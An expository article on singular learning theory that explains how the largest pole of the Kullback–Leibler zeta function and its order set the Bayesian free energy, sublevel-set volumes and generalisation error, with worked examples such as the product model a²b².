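# Zeta functions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the poles that set learning asymptotics

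## What is the zeta function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence?

The zeta function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a function of one complex variable that describes how much of a statistical model's parameter space gives distributions close to the one that generated the data. It belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe began in the late 1990s for models, such as neural networks, to which classical large-sample theory does not apply. The main point of interest is the function's largest pole, the first point on the negative real axis where it becomes infinite as its argument moves left from zero. The position of this pole and how fast the function grows near it determine how the Bayesian evidence for the model and its prediction error behave as data accumulate.

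### The model, the truth and the divergence

The definition uses a model, a true distribution and a prior. The model is a family of probability densities p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a closed and bounded subset W of ℝᵈ. The data X₁, …, Xₙ are independent samples from the unknown true distribution q(x). The prior φ(w) is a probability density on W that weights the parameters before any data are observed. Given the data, the posterior density of w is proportional to φ(w) times the product of the p(Xᵢ|w), and a Bayesian prediction averages p(x|w) over the posterior.

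The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w is from the truth. It is the average, over the true distribution, of a log ratio:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx.

K is never negative, and it is zero exactly when p(x|w) and q(x) are the same distribution. The set of true parameters, W₀, contains every w with K(w) = 0. If no parameter reproduces q, W₀ is empty, and the usual remedy is to subtract K's minimum value from K, as in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). We assume below that W₀ is not empty, that the prior is smooth and positive on W₀, and that K is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every parameter.

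A very small neural network, called the product model here, illustrates nearly everything. It has an input x with E[x²] = 1, weights a and b, and an output y = abx + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1/2. The prior is uniform on [0,1]², and the true value of ab is 0, so y is just noise. The divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance σ² is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². Here that is (abx)² for a given x, and averaging over x gives K(a,b) = a²b². The set W₀ consists of the edges a = 0 and b = 0 of the square, which meet at the origin. The two lines would cross there if the weights could also be negative.

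### Regular and singular models

A model is regular when W₀ is a single point and the Fisher information matrix there is positive definite, and singular otherwise. The entries of this matrix are averages of products of pairs of first derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to the parameters. At a true parameter, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of K, so if it is positive definite, K curves upwards in every direction.

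*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research* (Watanabe, 2024) applies this kind of test only at the best-fitting parameter, so one family can be regular for one truth and singular for another. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that distinct parameters always give distinct distributions and that the matrix be positive definite throughout the parameter space. The two definitions differ on a model such as y = a tanh(bx) + noise, with a and b between 0 and 1 and inputs spread over a range. When the truth is a = b = 1/2, no other pair fits and the classical theory applies. When the truth is pure noise, every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 fits. Singular cases are common in practice. *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) lists neural networks,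 Gaussian mixtures, Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines among the models with degenerate Fisher matrices.

In a regular model, K(w) has the Taylor approximation ½(w − w₀)ᵀ I (w − w₀) near the true parameter w₀, where I is the Fisher information matrix. The parameters with K(w) below a small ε then fill an ellipsoid. The function exp(−nK(w)), which is roughly the weight that n observations leave on w, is approximately Gaussian, with a width that shrinks as 1/√n in each of the d directions. The leading large-sample formulas depend on this geometry only through d.

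Suppose instead that W₀ is a curve. K is zero along it, so K has no curvature in at least one direction, the ellipsoid becomes an infinitely long tube, and the Gaussian integral in that direction is infinite. This is easy to handle if the curve is smooth. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) points out that when equivalent parameters form a smooth set of constant dimension, the redundant directions can be removed locally. In the product model with a true value of ab = 1/4, for example, W₀ is an arc of a hyperbola. With u = ab − 1/4 as a new coordinate, K = u², so K depends on only one of the two coordinates.

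This repair fails at a crossing, such as the origin in the earlier example where the truth is ab = 0. At a point (a, 0) on the edge, the second derivative of K is 2a² in the direction of b and zero in the direction of a. At the origin all second derivatives vanish, so the quadratic approximation there is the zero function, though K is not. Integrating across the edge at each point and then along it also fails, because the Gaussian bump at (a, 0) has a width in b proportional to 1/a, and the total of these widths, ∫ da/a, diverges as a approaches 0. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, makes the general point that no quadratic form approximates such a function near its zeros. Measuring how K vanishes therefore requires another method.

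### The zeta function and its poles

The zeta function supplies it. It is the integral of a complex power of the divergence, weighted by the prior:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, taken over W.

When z has a positive real part, the integral is finite because K is bounded above on W and K^z = exp(z log K) goes to zero wherever K does. In that half of the complex plane, ζ is holomorphic, meaning differentiable as a function of a complex variable. When z has a negative real part, |K^z| grows without bound near W₀ and the integral may be infinite.

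The function can outlive the integral. Holomorphic functions are so rigid that two of them which agree on a small disc agree on the whole of any connected region where both exist. A formula that matches ζ where the integral converges, and still makes sense further out, is therefore the only possible extension of ζ there. Mathematicians call this extension the analytic continuation. Hayashi (2020), in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, gives the simplest instance, with one parameter, K(w) = w² and a uniform prior on [0,1]:

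ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ w^(2z) dw = 1/(2z + 1).

The integral is finite only when the real part of z exceeds −1/2, but the fraction on the right is defined everywhere except at z = −1/2, where its denominator is zero. That point is a pole of order 1. A function has a pole of order k at z₀, where k is a positive whole number, if it grows like a constant times 1/(z − z₀)^k as z approaches z₀.

As in the example, the zeta function of any analytic K continues analytically to the entire complex plane except at its poles, which are all negative rational numbers. The learning coefficient λ is minus the largest pole, and the multiplicity m is the order of that pole. In the example, λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If K has no zeros on W, then K^z stays finite, ζ has no poles, and λ is taken to be infinite.

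λ can also be described without analytic continuation. Let z = −s with s positive. The function K^(−s) blows up along W₀, and the integral of K^(−s) φ is finite for s < λ and infinite for s ≥ λ. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) defines λ by this kind of local integrability. A small λ means that K is close to zero over a large region.

The same calculation in d dimensions recovers the classical parameter count. In a regular model, a change of coordinates turns K into the squared distance r² from the true parameter. In polar coordinates the volume element contributes a factor r^(d−1), and the integral over a ball of radius ε is a constant times

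∫₀^ε r^(2z+d−1) dr = ε^(2z+d) / (2z + d).

The pole is at −d/2 and has order 1, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. A singular model's λ is at most d/2 if its prior is positive at a true parameter w₀ in the interior of W. K has a minimum at w₀, so its gradient there is zero and K(w) ≤ C|w − w₀|² nearby for some constant C. For s > 0, K(w)^(−s) is therefore at least a constant multiple of |w − w₀|^(−2s) near w₀, and the integral of |w − w₀|^(−2s) already diverges at s = d/2.

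### The product model

Because K = a²b² separates into a factor for each weight, the double integral is a product of two copies of the integral just computed:

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ a^(2z) da · ∫₀¹ b^(2z) db = 1/(2z + 1)².

The only pole is at −1/2 and has order 2. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1 and m = 1.

The double pole comes from the corner where the two edges meet. If we keep only the parameters with a ≥ δ for some small δ > 0, the integral over a becomes (1 − δ^(2z+1))/(2z + 1). The numerator and denominator both vanish at z = −1/2, so this factor has no pole there, and its value is log(1/δ). Only the simple pole from b remains, with a coefficient that grows without limit as δ shrinks. With the truth at ab = 1/4, W₀ has no corner, K is u² in the coordinate u, and the pole at −1/2 is simple. Moving the truth from 1/4 to 0 raises m from 1 to 2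 but does not change λ.

In other models, the learning coefficient itself depends on the true function. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) considers a network that computes b·aʳ·xʳ, with r at least 2 and both weights between −1 and 1. When the true function is zero, K is a constant times b²a^(2r), and apart from constant factors ζ(z) is 1/[(2z + 1)(2rz + 1)]. This has simple poles at −1/2 and −1/(2r). The second is larger, so λ = 1/(2r), which is 1/4 for r = 2. When the true function is nonzero and realised inside the parameter square, λ is 1/2. Both this network and the product model follow a rule that Ferry and colleagues quote for products of functions in separate variables. The product has the smaller of the factors' thresholds, and when the thresholds are equal, their multiplicities add.

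The noise variance of 1/2 was a convenience. With noise variance σ² and mean squared input s, the divergence is cK, where c = s/(2σ²), and raising it to the power z multiplies ζ(z) by cᶻ. That factor is never zero or infinite, so the poles keep their locations and orders, and λ and m are the same at any noise level.

The prior matters almost as little, provided it is positive on W₀, but a prior that vanishes there can increase λ. In the one-parameter example, replacing the uniform density with φ(w) = 2w changes the zeta function to ∫₀¹ 2w^(2z+1) dw = 1/(z + 1), and λ doubles from 1/2 to 1. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe reports that it gives λ of at least d/2 in singular models.

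### Signs and factors of two

Sign conventions for the zeta function vary. Watanabe raises K to the power z, which gives negative poles, and *Programs as Singularities* (2025) and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) use the same convention. Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) uses K^(−z), so the poles are positive and λ is the smallest. Graziani also uses K^(−z) and, like Lin, writes θ for the multiplicity. Many authors call λ the real log canonical threshold of K, a name from algebraic geometry.

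Published values for "the threshold" of a set of functions can differ by a factor of two without any disagreement about the model, and this is easier to miss than a difference in sign. K is often comparable to a sum of squares f₁² + … + fᵣ², and it is then convenient to define the threshold for the functions f₁, …, fᵣ themselves. Lin does this by integrating the sum of squares to the power −z/2. In the product model the single function is f = ab, so the integral is 1/(1 − z)² and the threshold of ab is 1, twice the learning coefficient. Ferry and colleagues use the power −z instead, which gives ab a threshold of 1/2.

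### Watanabe's papers of 1999–2001

Watanabe credits the integral to the mathematician Israel Gel'fand. Analysts had studied its poles for decades, as a question about powers of polynomials and analytic functions, before statisticians used it. It is different from the Riemann zeta function, though in both cases the behaviour of an analytically continued function in the complex plane governs an asymptotic law.

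A quick series of papers established the link with learning. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (1999) proved that the free energy of a singular model, the quantity that Bayesian model selection minimises, grows like λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The proof used the b-function, a polynomial that Mikio Sato and others had introduced in algebraic analysis. Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, a companion paper for that year's NIPS machine-learning conference, showed that the largest pole of a function J(z) and the order of that pole determine λ and m, where J(z) is the integral of the divergence to the power z over parameters close to W₀. It also gave the bounds 0 < λ ≤ d/2 and 1 ≤ m ≤ d, and worked out the example of a network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx) with four weights, whose true output is zero. This network has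 m = 1 and λ = 2/3, compared with 2 for half its parameter count.

That paper connected J to the free energy through the density of parameters at each level of the divergence, but did not call J a zeta function. Watanabe first used that name in the series at the next year's conference, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*. A full journal version, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001), appeared in *Neural Computation*.

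The pair (λ, m) governs three quantities. The prior probability that K(w) is below a small number t shrinks in proportion to t^λ (−log t)^(m−1). The free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood of n observations, contains the penalty λ log n − (m − 1) log log n on top of a term that does not depend on the model. The expected prediction error, measured as the divergence from the truth to the Bayesian predictive distribution, falls like λ/n. For a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion. The product model has two weights, but its penalty is only ½ log n − log log n, compared with log n for a regular model of the same size, and its prediction error falls like 1/(2n) instead of 1/n.

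## How does the largest pole fix the volume of near-optimal parameters?

The law for small values of K involves only the prior and the divergence, with no data. Let V(t) be the prior probability that K(w) < t, which is the volume of near-optimal parameters, and let v(t) be its derivative, the state density. These two functions reduce a problem in d dimensions to a problem in one. To integrate any function F of the divergence over the parameter space, we can sort the parameters by the value t that K takes and add up the contributions level by level:

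∫ F(K(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫₀^∞ F(t) v(t) dt.

With F(t) = t^z, the left side is the zeta function. With F(t) = e^(−nt), it is the averaged evidence Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. So

ζ(z) = ∫₀^∞ t^z v(t) dt and Z(n) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−nt) v(t) dt.

The first integral is the Mellin transform of v and the second is its Laplace transform. (Most textbooks define the Mellin transform with t^(s−1) instead of t^z, which shifts every pole by one.) Yamazaki (2012), in *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy*, draws the relations between these functions as a chain with v in the middle and notes that the asymptotic form of any one gives the others.

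The "averaged evidence" Z(n) is the marginal likelihood divided by the true density of the data, with the log-likelihood ratio at each w replaced by its average. It therefore leaves out the fluctuations in real samples. Averaging the original quotient over data sets instead gives 1 at every n in the product model.

The state density at t is the integral, over the level set K = t, of the prior density divided by the length of the gradient of K. Lin identifies it with the Gelfand–Leray function in the treatise on singularities by Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko.

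### One term at a time

Suppose first that v(t) = t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) for t between 0 and 1, and zero beyond. The substitution t = e^(−x) turns its Mellin transform into a familiar integral:

∫₀¹ t^(z+λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) dt = ∫₀^∞ x^(m−1) e^(−(z+λ)x) dx = (m−1)! / (z+λ)^m.

The power of t sets the location of the pole, and each factor of −log t raises its order by one. For the Laplace transform, substitute s = nt:

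∫₀¹ e^(−nt) t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) dt = n^(−λ) ∫₀ⁿ e^(−s) s^(λ−1) (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds.

Because of the factor e^(−s), the integral comes mostly from moderate values of s, where log s is small compared with log n. To leading order, the result is Γ(λ) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), where Γ(λ) = ∫₀^∞ s^(λ−1) e^(−s) ds is the Gamma function.

Now let C/(z+λ)^m be the leading part of ζ at its largest pole. Matching terms, and integrating v once to get V, gives

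v(t) ≈ C/(m−1)! · t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1),

V(t) ≈ C/(λ (m−1)!) · t^λ (−log t)^(m−1),

Z(n) ≈ C Γ(λ)/(m−1)! · n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

The last two lines imply that Z(n) ≈ Γ(λ+1) V(1/n). The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 where K is much larger, so it acts as a soft cut-off at K = 1/n. The averaged evidence is therefore approximately the prior mass of the parameters whose divergence is below 1/n, up to the constant factor Γ(λ+1). For λ between 0 and 1, this factor lies between 0.88 and 1.

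### Why the largest pole dominates

The zeta function usually has many poles, and each contributes terms of the same form to v and V, with its own exponent. The pole nearest zero has the smallest exponent, so its terms are the largest when t is small. The logarithmic factors don't change this order, because if λ₁ < λ₂, the ratio of the second volume term to the first is a constant times t^(λ₂−λ₁) |log t|^(m₂−m₁), which goes to zero with t whatever the multiplicities are. Grulha (2026) states this comparison as a "dominance" lemma in *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets*. Multiplicity matters only between terms with the same exponent, where the term with the highest power of the logarithm is the largest.

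Two poles are at work when K = a²b⁴ and the prior is uniform on [0,1]². Apart from a constant factor, this is the divergence of Graziani's network with r = 2, and its zeta function splits into partial fractions:

ζ(z) = 1/[(2z+1)(4z+1)] = ½ [1/(z+¼) − 1/(z+½)].

Converting each fraction back to a power of t gives v(t) = ½(t^(−3/4) − t^(−1/2)) and V(t) = 2t^(1/4) − t^(1/2) for t up to 1. Poles below the largest can contribute negative terms, and here the pole at −1/2 contributes −t^(1/2) to V(t). The size of this term is 5% of the leading term at t = 10⁻⁴ and 0.5% at t = 10⁻⁸.

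The largest pole's term can take much longer to dominate when two poles are close. For the complex polynomial x⁴ + x²y³ + y⁷, Grulha finds that the volume of the set where its absolute value is below ε has leading terms proportional to ε^(5/6) and ε^(6/7). The ratio of the second term to the first is proportional to ε^(1/42), so ε has to shrink by a factor of 10⁴² for that ratio to fall by a factor of ten. The largest pole gives the correct limit, but its term alone would approximate the volume poorly at any realistic scale.

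### All the coefficients at once

The dictionary extends beyond the leading term. Lin's Theorem 2.10 gives the whole asymptotic expansion of the averaged evidence:

Z(n) ~ Σ_α Σ_{i=1..d} c_{α,i} n^(−α) (log n)^(i−1),

where −α runs over the poles of ζ. Write D_{α,j} for the coefficient of (z+α)^(−j) in the Laurent expansion of ζ at −α, that is, its expansion in positive and negative powers of z+α. Then

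c_{α,i} = 1/(i−1)! · Σ_{j=i..d} (−1)^(j−i) · Γ^((j−i))(α)/(j−i)! · D_{α,j},

where Γ^((k)) is the k-th derivative of the Gamma function. Lin's own formula has different signs because of the opposite sign convention.

A pole of order m produces m terms in Z(n), with powers of log n from m−1 down to 0. The coefficient of the highest power depends only on D_{α,m}. The coefficients of the lower powers combine several Laurent coefficients with derivatives of Γ, so they can be nonzero even when the corresponding Laurent coefficient is zero.

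Lin proves the theorem by passing from ζ to v and from v to Z(n). A shorter route skips v and also explains where the derivatives come from. The Mellin–Barnes formula writes e^(−x) as an integral of Γ(−s) x^s over a vertical line in the complex plane. Putting x = nK(w) and averaging over the prior gives

Z(n) = (1/2πi) ∫ Γ(−s) n^s ζ(s) ds,

over a vertical line between −λ and 0. Moving the line to the left past a pole of ζ adds the residue of Γ(−s) n^s ζ(s) there, which is the coefficient of (s+α)^(−1). To find it, expand all three factors in powers of s+α. The factor n^s supplies the powers of log n, Γ(−s) supplies its derivatives at α, and ζ supplies the D_{α,j}. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) takes this route for Laplace integrals of the same form, and computes the residue at the leading pole in resolved coordinates.

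The theorem applies to compact parameter sets defined by analytic inequalities, even when W₀, the set where K vanishes, includes boundary points. Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko's formulas did not cover boundaries. The product model on [0,1]² needs the extension because its W₀ consists of two edges of the square. Only parameters near W₀ matter for the expansion, since the region where K ≥ δ, for any fixed δ > 0, adds no poles to ζ and at most a constant times e^(−δn) to Z(n).

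### The product model in numbers

In the product model K = a²b², so K < t means ab < √t. For 0 < t ≤ 1, the area of that part of the square is

V(t) = √t + ∫_{√t}^1 (√t/a) da = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)).

The first term comes from a < √t, where every b qualifies, and the integral comes from larger a, where b must be below √t/a. Differentiating gives

v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t),

whose Mellin transform is ¼/(z+½)² = 1/(2z+1)², the zeta function of the previous section. So D_{1/2,2} = ¼, and D_{1/2,1} = 0 because ζ has no simple-pole part. Lin's formula gives c₂ = Γ(½)/4 = √π/4 and c₁ = −Γ′(½)/4. Since Γ′(½) = −√π (γ + 2 log 2), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant,

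Z(n) ≈ (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96).

There are no other poles, and the remaining error is exponentially small in n. At n = 10,000 the formula gives 0.0495. The leading term alone, which omits the constant 1.96, gives 0.0408, which is 18% too low. Its relative error shrinks like 1/log n, so it comes within 10% only when n reaches about 47 million.

For comparison, the regression y = a + bx + noise is a regular model with two parameters. With the same noise variance and prior, an input x with mean 0 and mean square 1, and true values a = b = ½, its divergence is (a−½)² + (b−½)², the squared distance from the centre of the square. V(t) is then the area of a disc, πt, and Z(n) is π/n with an exponentially small error.

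| | Regular regression | Product model, K = a²b² | K = a²b⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ and m | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 2 | 1/4 and 1 |
| V(t) for small t | πt | √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)) | 2t^(1/4) − t^(1/2) |
| Z(n) for large n | π/n | (√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96) | 1.81 n^(−1/4) − 0.89 n^(−1/2) |
| V(0.0001) | 0.0003 | 0.056 | 0.19 |
| Z(10,000) | 0.0003 | 0.0495 | 0.172 |

All three models have two parameters and a uniform prior on the same square. The divergence is below 0.0001 for about one prior draw in 3,200 in the regular model, one in 18 in the product model and one in 5 in the third. At n = 10,000, the product model's averaged evidence is about 158 times the regular model's.

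The volume law also gives λ a meaning without complex analysis. Watanabe writes λ as the limit of log V(t)/log t and interprets it as a generalised dimension of the set where K = 0. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which studies the delayed improvement of some neural networks on unseen data, uses the same expansion to interpret the coefficient geometrically. When m exceeds 1, log V(t)/log t converges slowly. In the product model, it is 0.31 at t = 10⁻⁴ and 0.43 at t = 10⁻²⁰, below its limit of 1/2 because the logarithmic factor enlarges the volume.

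### When the transform may be inverted

Going from v to ζ needs no special conditions, since direct integration of each term in the expansion of v produces its pole. Going from ζ back to v is harder because the correspondence between poles and asymptotic terms depends on how the continued transform grows, as *Asymptotic analysis via Mellin transforms for small deviations* explains. *Extented Paley-Wiener type theorems for the Mellin and Fourier transforms* (2016) states the direct and converse mapping theorems separately.

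The poles alone do not determine how a density v(t) behaves as t goes to zero. For example, let v(t) = t^(λ−1) (1 + sin(1/t)) for t between 0 and 1. Repeated integration by parts extends the Mellin transform of the sine term to the whole plane without any poles. The full transform therefore has the same single pole as that of t^(λ−1), but v keeps oscillating between 0 and 2t^(λ−1) as t goes to zero. No analytic K produces such a density, but its poles do not rule it out. The oscillation affects the size of the transform on vertical lines, far from the real axis.

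The inversion formula makes the requirement precise. For c > −λ,

v(t) = (1/2πi) ∫ ζ(z) t^(−z−1) dz, over the line where the real part of z is c.

We can extract the leading term by moving the line of integration to the left of −λ. *The weak heat kernel asymptotic expansion and the quantum double suspension* (2010) does this for a related expansion by joining the old and new lines into a tall rectangle. The residue at the pole gives the asymptotic term. If ζ decays fast enough, the integrals over the horizontal sides vanish as the rectangle grows taller, and the integral over the new line is of smaller order in t.

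*Expansion by Regions Derivation from the Mellin Transform* (2026) gives a sufficient decay rate for the transform, which is O((1+|τ|)^(−1−ε)) on a line z = σ + iτ, for some ε > 0. The paper verifies this for its own integrals by integrating by parts twice, since each integration puts a factor that grows like |τ| in the denominator. The product model meets the condition because |1/(2z+1)²| falls like 1/(4τ²). With a single weight and K = w², ζ is 1/(2z+1), which falls like 1/|τ|, too slowly to meet the condition. The slow decay comes from the sudden drop of v from 1/2 to 0 at t = 1, far from the region of interest, and a smooth cut-off removes that drop.

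Weaker conditions suffice for the volume, because V never decreases and integration smooths out oscillations. In the sine example, V(t) is still t^λ/λ to leading order. A theorem in *Igusa integrals and volume asymptotics in analytic and adelic geometry* (2009) allows ζ to grow like any fixed power of |τ| on a line to the left of −λ, provided that −λ is the only pole on or to the right of that line. Applied to 1/K, it shows that V(t) is t^λ times a polynomial in log(1/t), plus an error term with a higher power of t. The Ikehara–Wiener theorem, which *The growth and distribution of large circles on translation surfaces* (2021) uses to count lengths, requires no growth condition. It gives only the leading term, and it requires a simple pole with no other pole on the same vertical line, so it does not cover the product model's double pole.

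Z(n) is more forgiving still. In the Mellin–Barnes integral, Γ(−s) decays exponentially along vertical lines and overwhelms any polynomial growth of ζ.

### A calculation without complex analysis

*Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) avoids inversion. It starts from coordinates on [0,1]^d in which K is a monomial, u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d), and the prior density is proportional to u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d). A change of variables called resolution of singularities reduces any analytic K to pieces of this kind.

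If u is a random draw from the prior, −log K is a sum of independent terms −2k_j log u_j. Each term with k_j > 0 has an exponential distribution with rate λ_j = (h_j+1)/(2k_j), so the probability that it exceeds x is e^(−λ_j x). The event K < t is the event that the sum exceeds log(1/t). When m terms share the same rate λ and there are no others, the sum has a Gamma distribution, and changing variables back to t gives

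v(t) = λ^m/(m−1)! · t^(λ−1) (log(1/t))^(m−1).

In the product model −log a² and −log b² both have rate 1/2, which reproduces v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t) in one line.

In probabilistic terms, the pole's distance from zero is the slowest rate among the terms, and its order is the number of terms with that rate. A logarithm appears when several terms share the slowest rate, because a large total can then be split among them in many ways. For example, a product ab can be tiny because a is tiny, because b is tiny, or because both are moderately small. If one term has a slower rate than all the others, large totals come almost entirely from that term, and no logarithm appears.

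With unequal rates the exact density is more complicated, so Bhattacharya and colleagues compare the sum with simpler Gamma variables that are stochastically smaller or larger. This bounds Z(n) between two constant multiples of n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Multiplying the prior by a positive analytic function does not change this order. The proof uses only elementary probability, but it does not give the lower-order coefficients in Lin's expansion.

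### Volumes of sublevel sets

Outside statistics, the set where |f| < ε is called a sublevel set of f, and the link between its volume V and the poles of a zeta function goes back to Atiyah, Varchenko and Igusa. Grulha's 2026 paper recovers the poles from the volume for holomorphic functions. The leading exponent is the limit of log V/log ε. The procedure then finds the power of the logarithm and the coefficient, subtracts that term and repeats. The exponents in ε are twice the complex thresholds because the paper's zeta function integrates |f|^(−2s).

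Grulha's theorem assumes an expansion with one power of the logarithm for each exponent. The product model does not fit this form, because its volume contains both √t log(1/t) and √t. The complex function xy, one of the paper's examples, does not fit either, since its sublevel volume on the region |x|, |y| < 1 is π²ε²(1 + 2 log(1/ε)). The recursion still works if it subtracts each power of the logarithm separately, because the terms remain strictly ordered by size.

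Other recent results bound the volume without finding its exact exponent. *Energy estimates for level sets of holomorphic functions* (2026) uses the Łojasiewicz inequality, by which the gradient near a zero of f is at least a constant times |f|^α for some α < 1. Integrating over the level sets bounds the volume of the set where |f| < ε by a multiple of ε^(2−2α). For f = xy, the best α is 1/2, which gives a bound of order ε, but the true volume is of order ε² log(1/ε). The bound is loose because the inequality limits how small the gradient can be without accounting for how few points have a gradient that small.

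*Effective quasianalytic Remez inequalities on tame sets* (2026) goes beyond analytic functions to quasianalytic ones, which are determined by their derivatives at a single point even though their Taylor series may diverge. It bounds the volumes of their sublevel sets and shows that, for such a function f, the integral of |f|^(−α) converges for 0 < α < 1/N, where N is a constant that depends on f. If K is such a function and the prior density is bounded, λ is therefore at least 1/N, even where no theorem guarantees that ζ has an analytic continuation.

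## What do the pole and its order say about learning from data?

Unlike the averaged evidence Z(n), the free energy includes the randomness of real samples. For n observations,

F_n = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw.

Let L_n(w) be the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w) over the sample, and let w₀ be any true parameter. Watanabe's theorem is that

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

O_p(1) is a random term whose typical size does not grow with n. The first term, nL_n(w₀), is the loss at the true parameter, which is the same for every model that contains q. The next two terms together are the extra loss from not knowing the parameter in advance.

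Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, lists four conditions:

- The parameter set is compact, has an interior, and has a boundary given by analytic functions.
- The prior density is a non-negative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
- The log ratio f(x,w) = log[q(x)/p(x|w)] depends analytically on w, and its sixth moment under q is finite.
- Near W₀, the mean of f² is at most a constant times the mean of f, which is K(w).

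The fourth condition holds whenever the model contains q. K is then the mean of f + e^(−f) − 1, which is close to f²/2 when f is small. In the product model, f = a²b²x² − 2abxy, and the mean of f² is 2K + K²E[x⁴].

For a regular model, the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). BIC, however, evaluates the loss at the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ because w₀ is unknown. In a regular model that contains q, using ŵ lowers the loss term by about d/2 on average, whatever the sample size. In a singular model, the reduction also stays bounded as n grows, but Watanabe warns that it can be much larger than d/2 and advises against using ŵ there.

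At n = 10,000, log n is 9.21, so a regular model with 100 parameters has a penalty of about 460. A singular model of the same size with λ = 10 and m = 1 has a penalty of about 92, the same as a regular model with 20 parameters. If both models contain q, the singular one has the larger marginal likelihood by a factor of about n⁴⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰, apart from factors that do not grow with n. The regular model would need a loss lower by 0.037 per observation to offset that gap.

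### Why sampling noise changes only the constant

Let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀), the sample version of K. Then

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + F_n⁰, where F_n⁰ = −log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

F_n⁰ is the normalised free energy. It differs from −log Z(n) only in having K_n where Z(n) has K. At each w, K_n(w) has mean K(w), and the fourth condition limits its standard deviation to a constant times √(K(w)/n). So

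nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) is a random quantity with mean zero and bounded variance. The noise term can outweigh nK only where nK is at most of order one. But those are the parameters with divergence below about 1/n, which already supply most of Z(n). If noise widens that region from K < 1/n to K < c/n, its volume grows by a factor of about c^λ, which does not depend on n.

To make this argument rigorous, one has to control ξ_n near W₀, where its definition becomes 0/0. Even in a regular model with K = a² + b² and f approximately linear in a and b near the origin, f/√K has a limit at the origin that depends on the direction of approach. Polar coordinates fix this, because √K is then the radius r, and the limit of f/r is a smooth function of the angle. Resolution of singularities does the same for any analytic K. Watanabe shows that in the new coordinates u, √K is a monomial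 that divides f, so ξ_n extends to W₀ and converges to a Gaussian process.

With t = nK, the exponent −nK_n becomes −t + √t ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears explicitly. The sample size enters through the volume law, which makes the prior density of t near a fixed value proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The noise multiplies the evidence by a random factor but doesn't change the exponents of n and log n. Bhattacharya and colleagues reach the same leading behaviour by conditioning on the value of K, and their representation of the random evidence is exact at finite n.

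The random factor has a simple form in the product model, where ξ_n is nearly the same everywhere on W₀ and approaches √2 g, with g a standard normal variable. For large n, the normalised evidence is Z(n) multiplied by

2 e^(g²/2) Φ(g),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The factor is 1 at g = 0, 14.4 at g = 2 and 0.34 at g = −2. For about 95% of data sets, then, F_n⁰ lies between 2.7 below and 1.1 above −log Z(n). At n = 10,000, −log Z(n) is only 3.0, so in this small model the "constant" term is as important as the logarithms. The factor also has an infinite mean. This explains how the evidence quotient can average exactly 1 at every n while its typical value shrinks like n^(−1/2) log n, since rare data sets with very large g hold up the average.

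### Bounds on the mean free energy

One half of the theorem for the mean of F_n⁰ takes only a few lines. Let ρ(w) = exp(−nK(w)) φ(w)/Z(n), a probability density that does not depend on the data. Then

∫ exp(−nK_n) φ dw = Z(n) ∫ exp(−n(K_n − K)) ρ dw ≥ Z(n) exp(−n ∫ (K_n − K) ρ dw).

The last step is Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Now take minus the logarithm of both sides and average over data sets. The integral of (K_n − K)ρ averages to zero, because K_n(w) has mean K(w) at every w. Therefore

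E[F_n⁰] ≤ −log Z(n) = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

The inequality holds at every n, and in the product model it limits the mean to 3.0 at n = 10,000.

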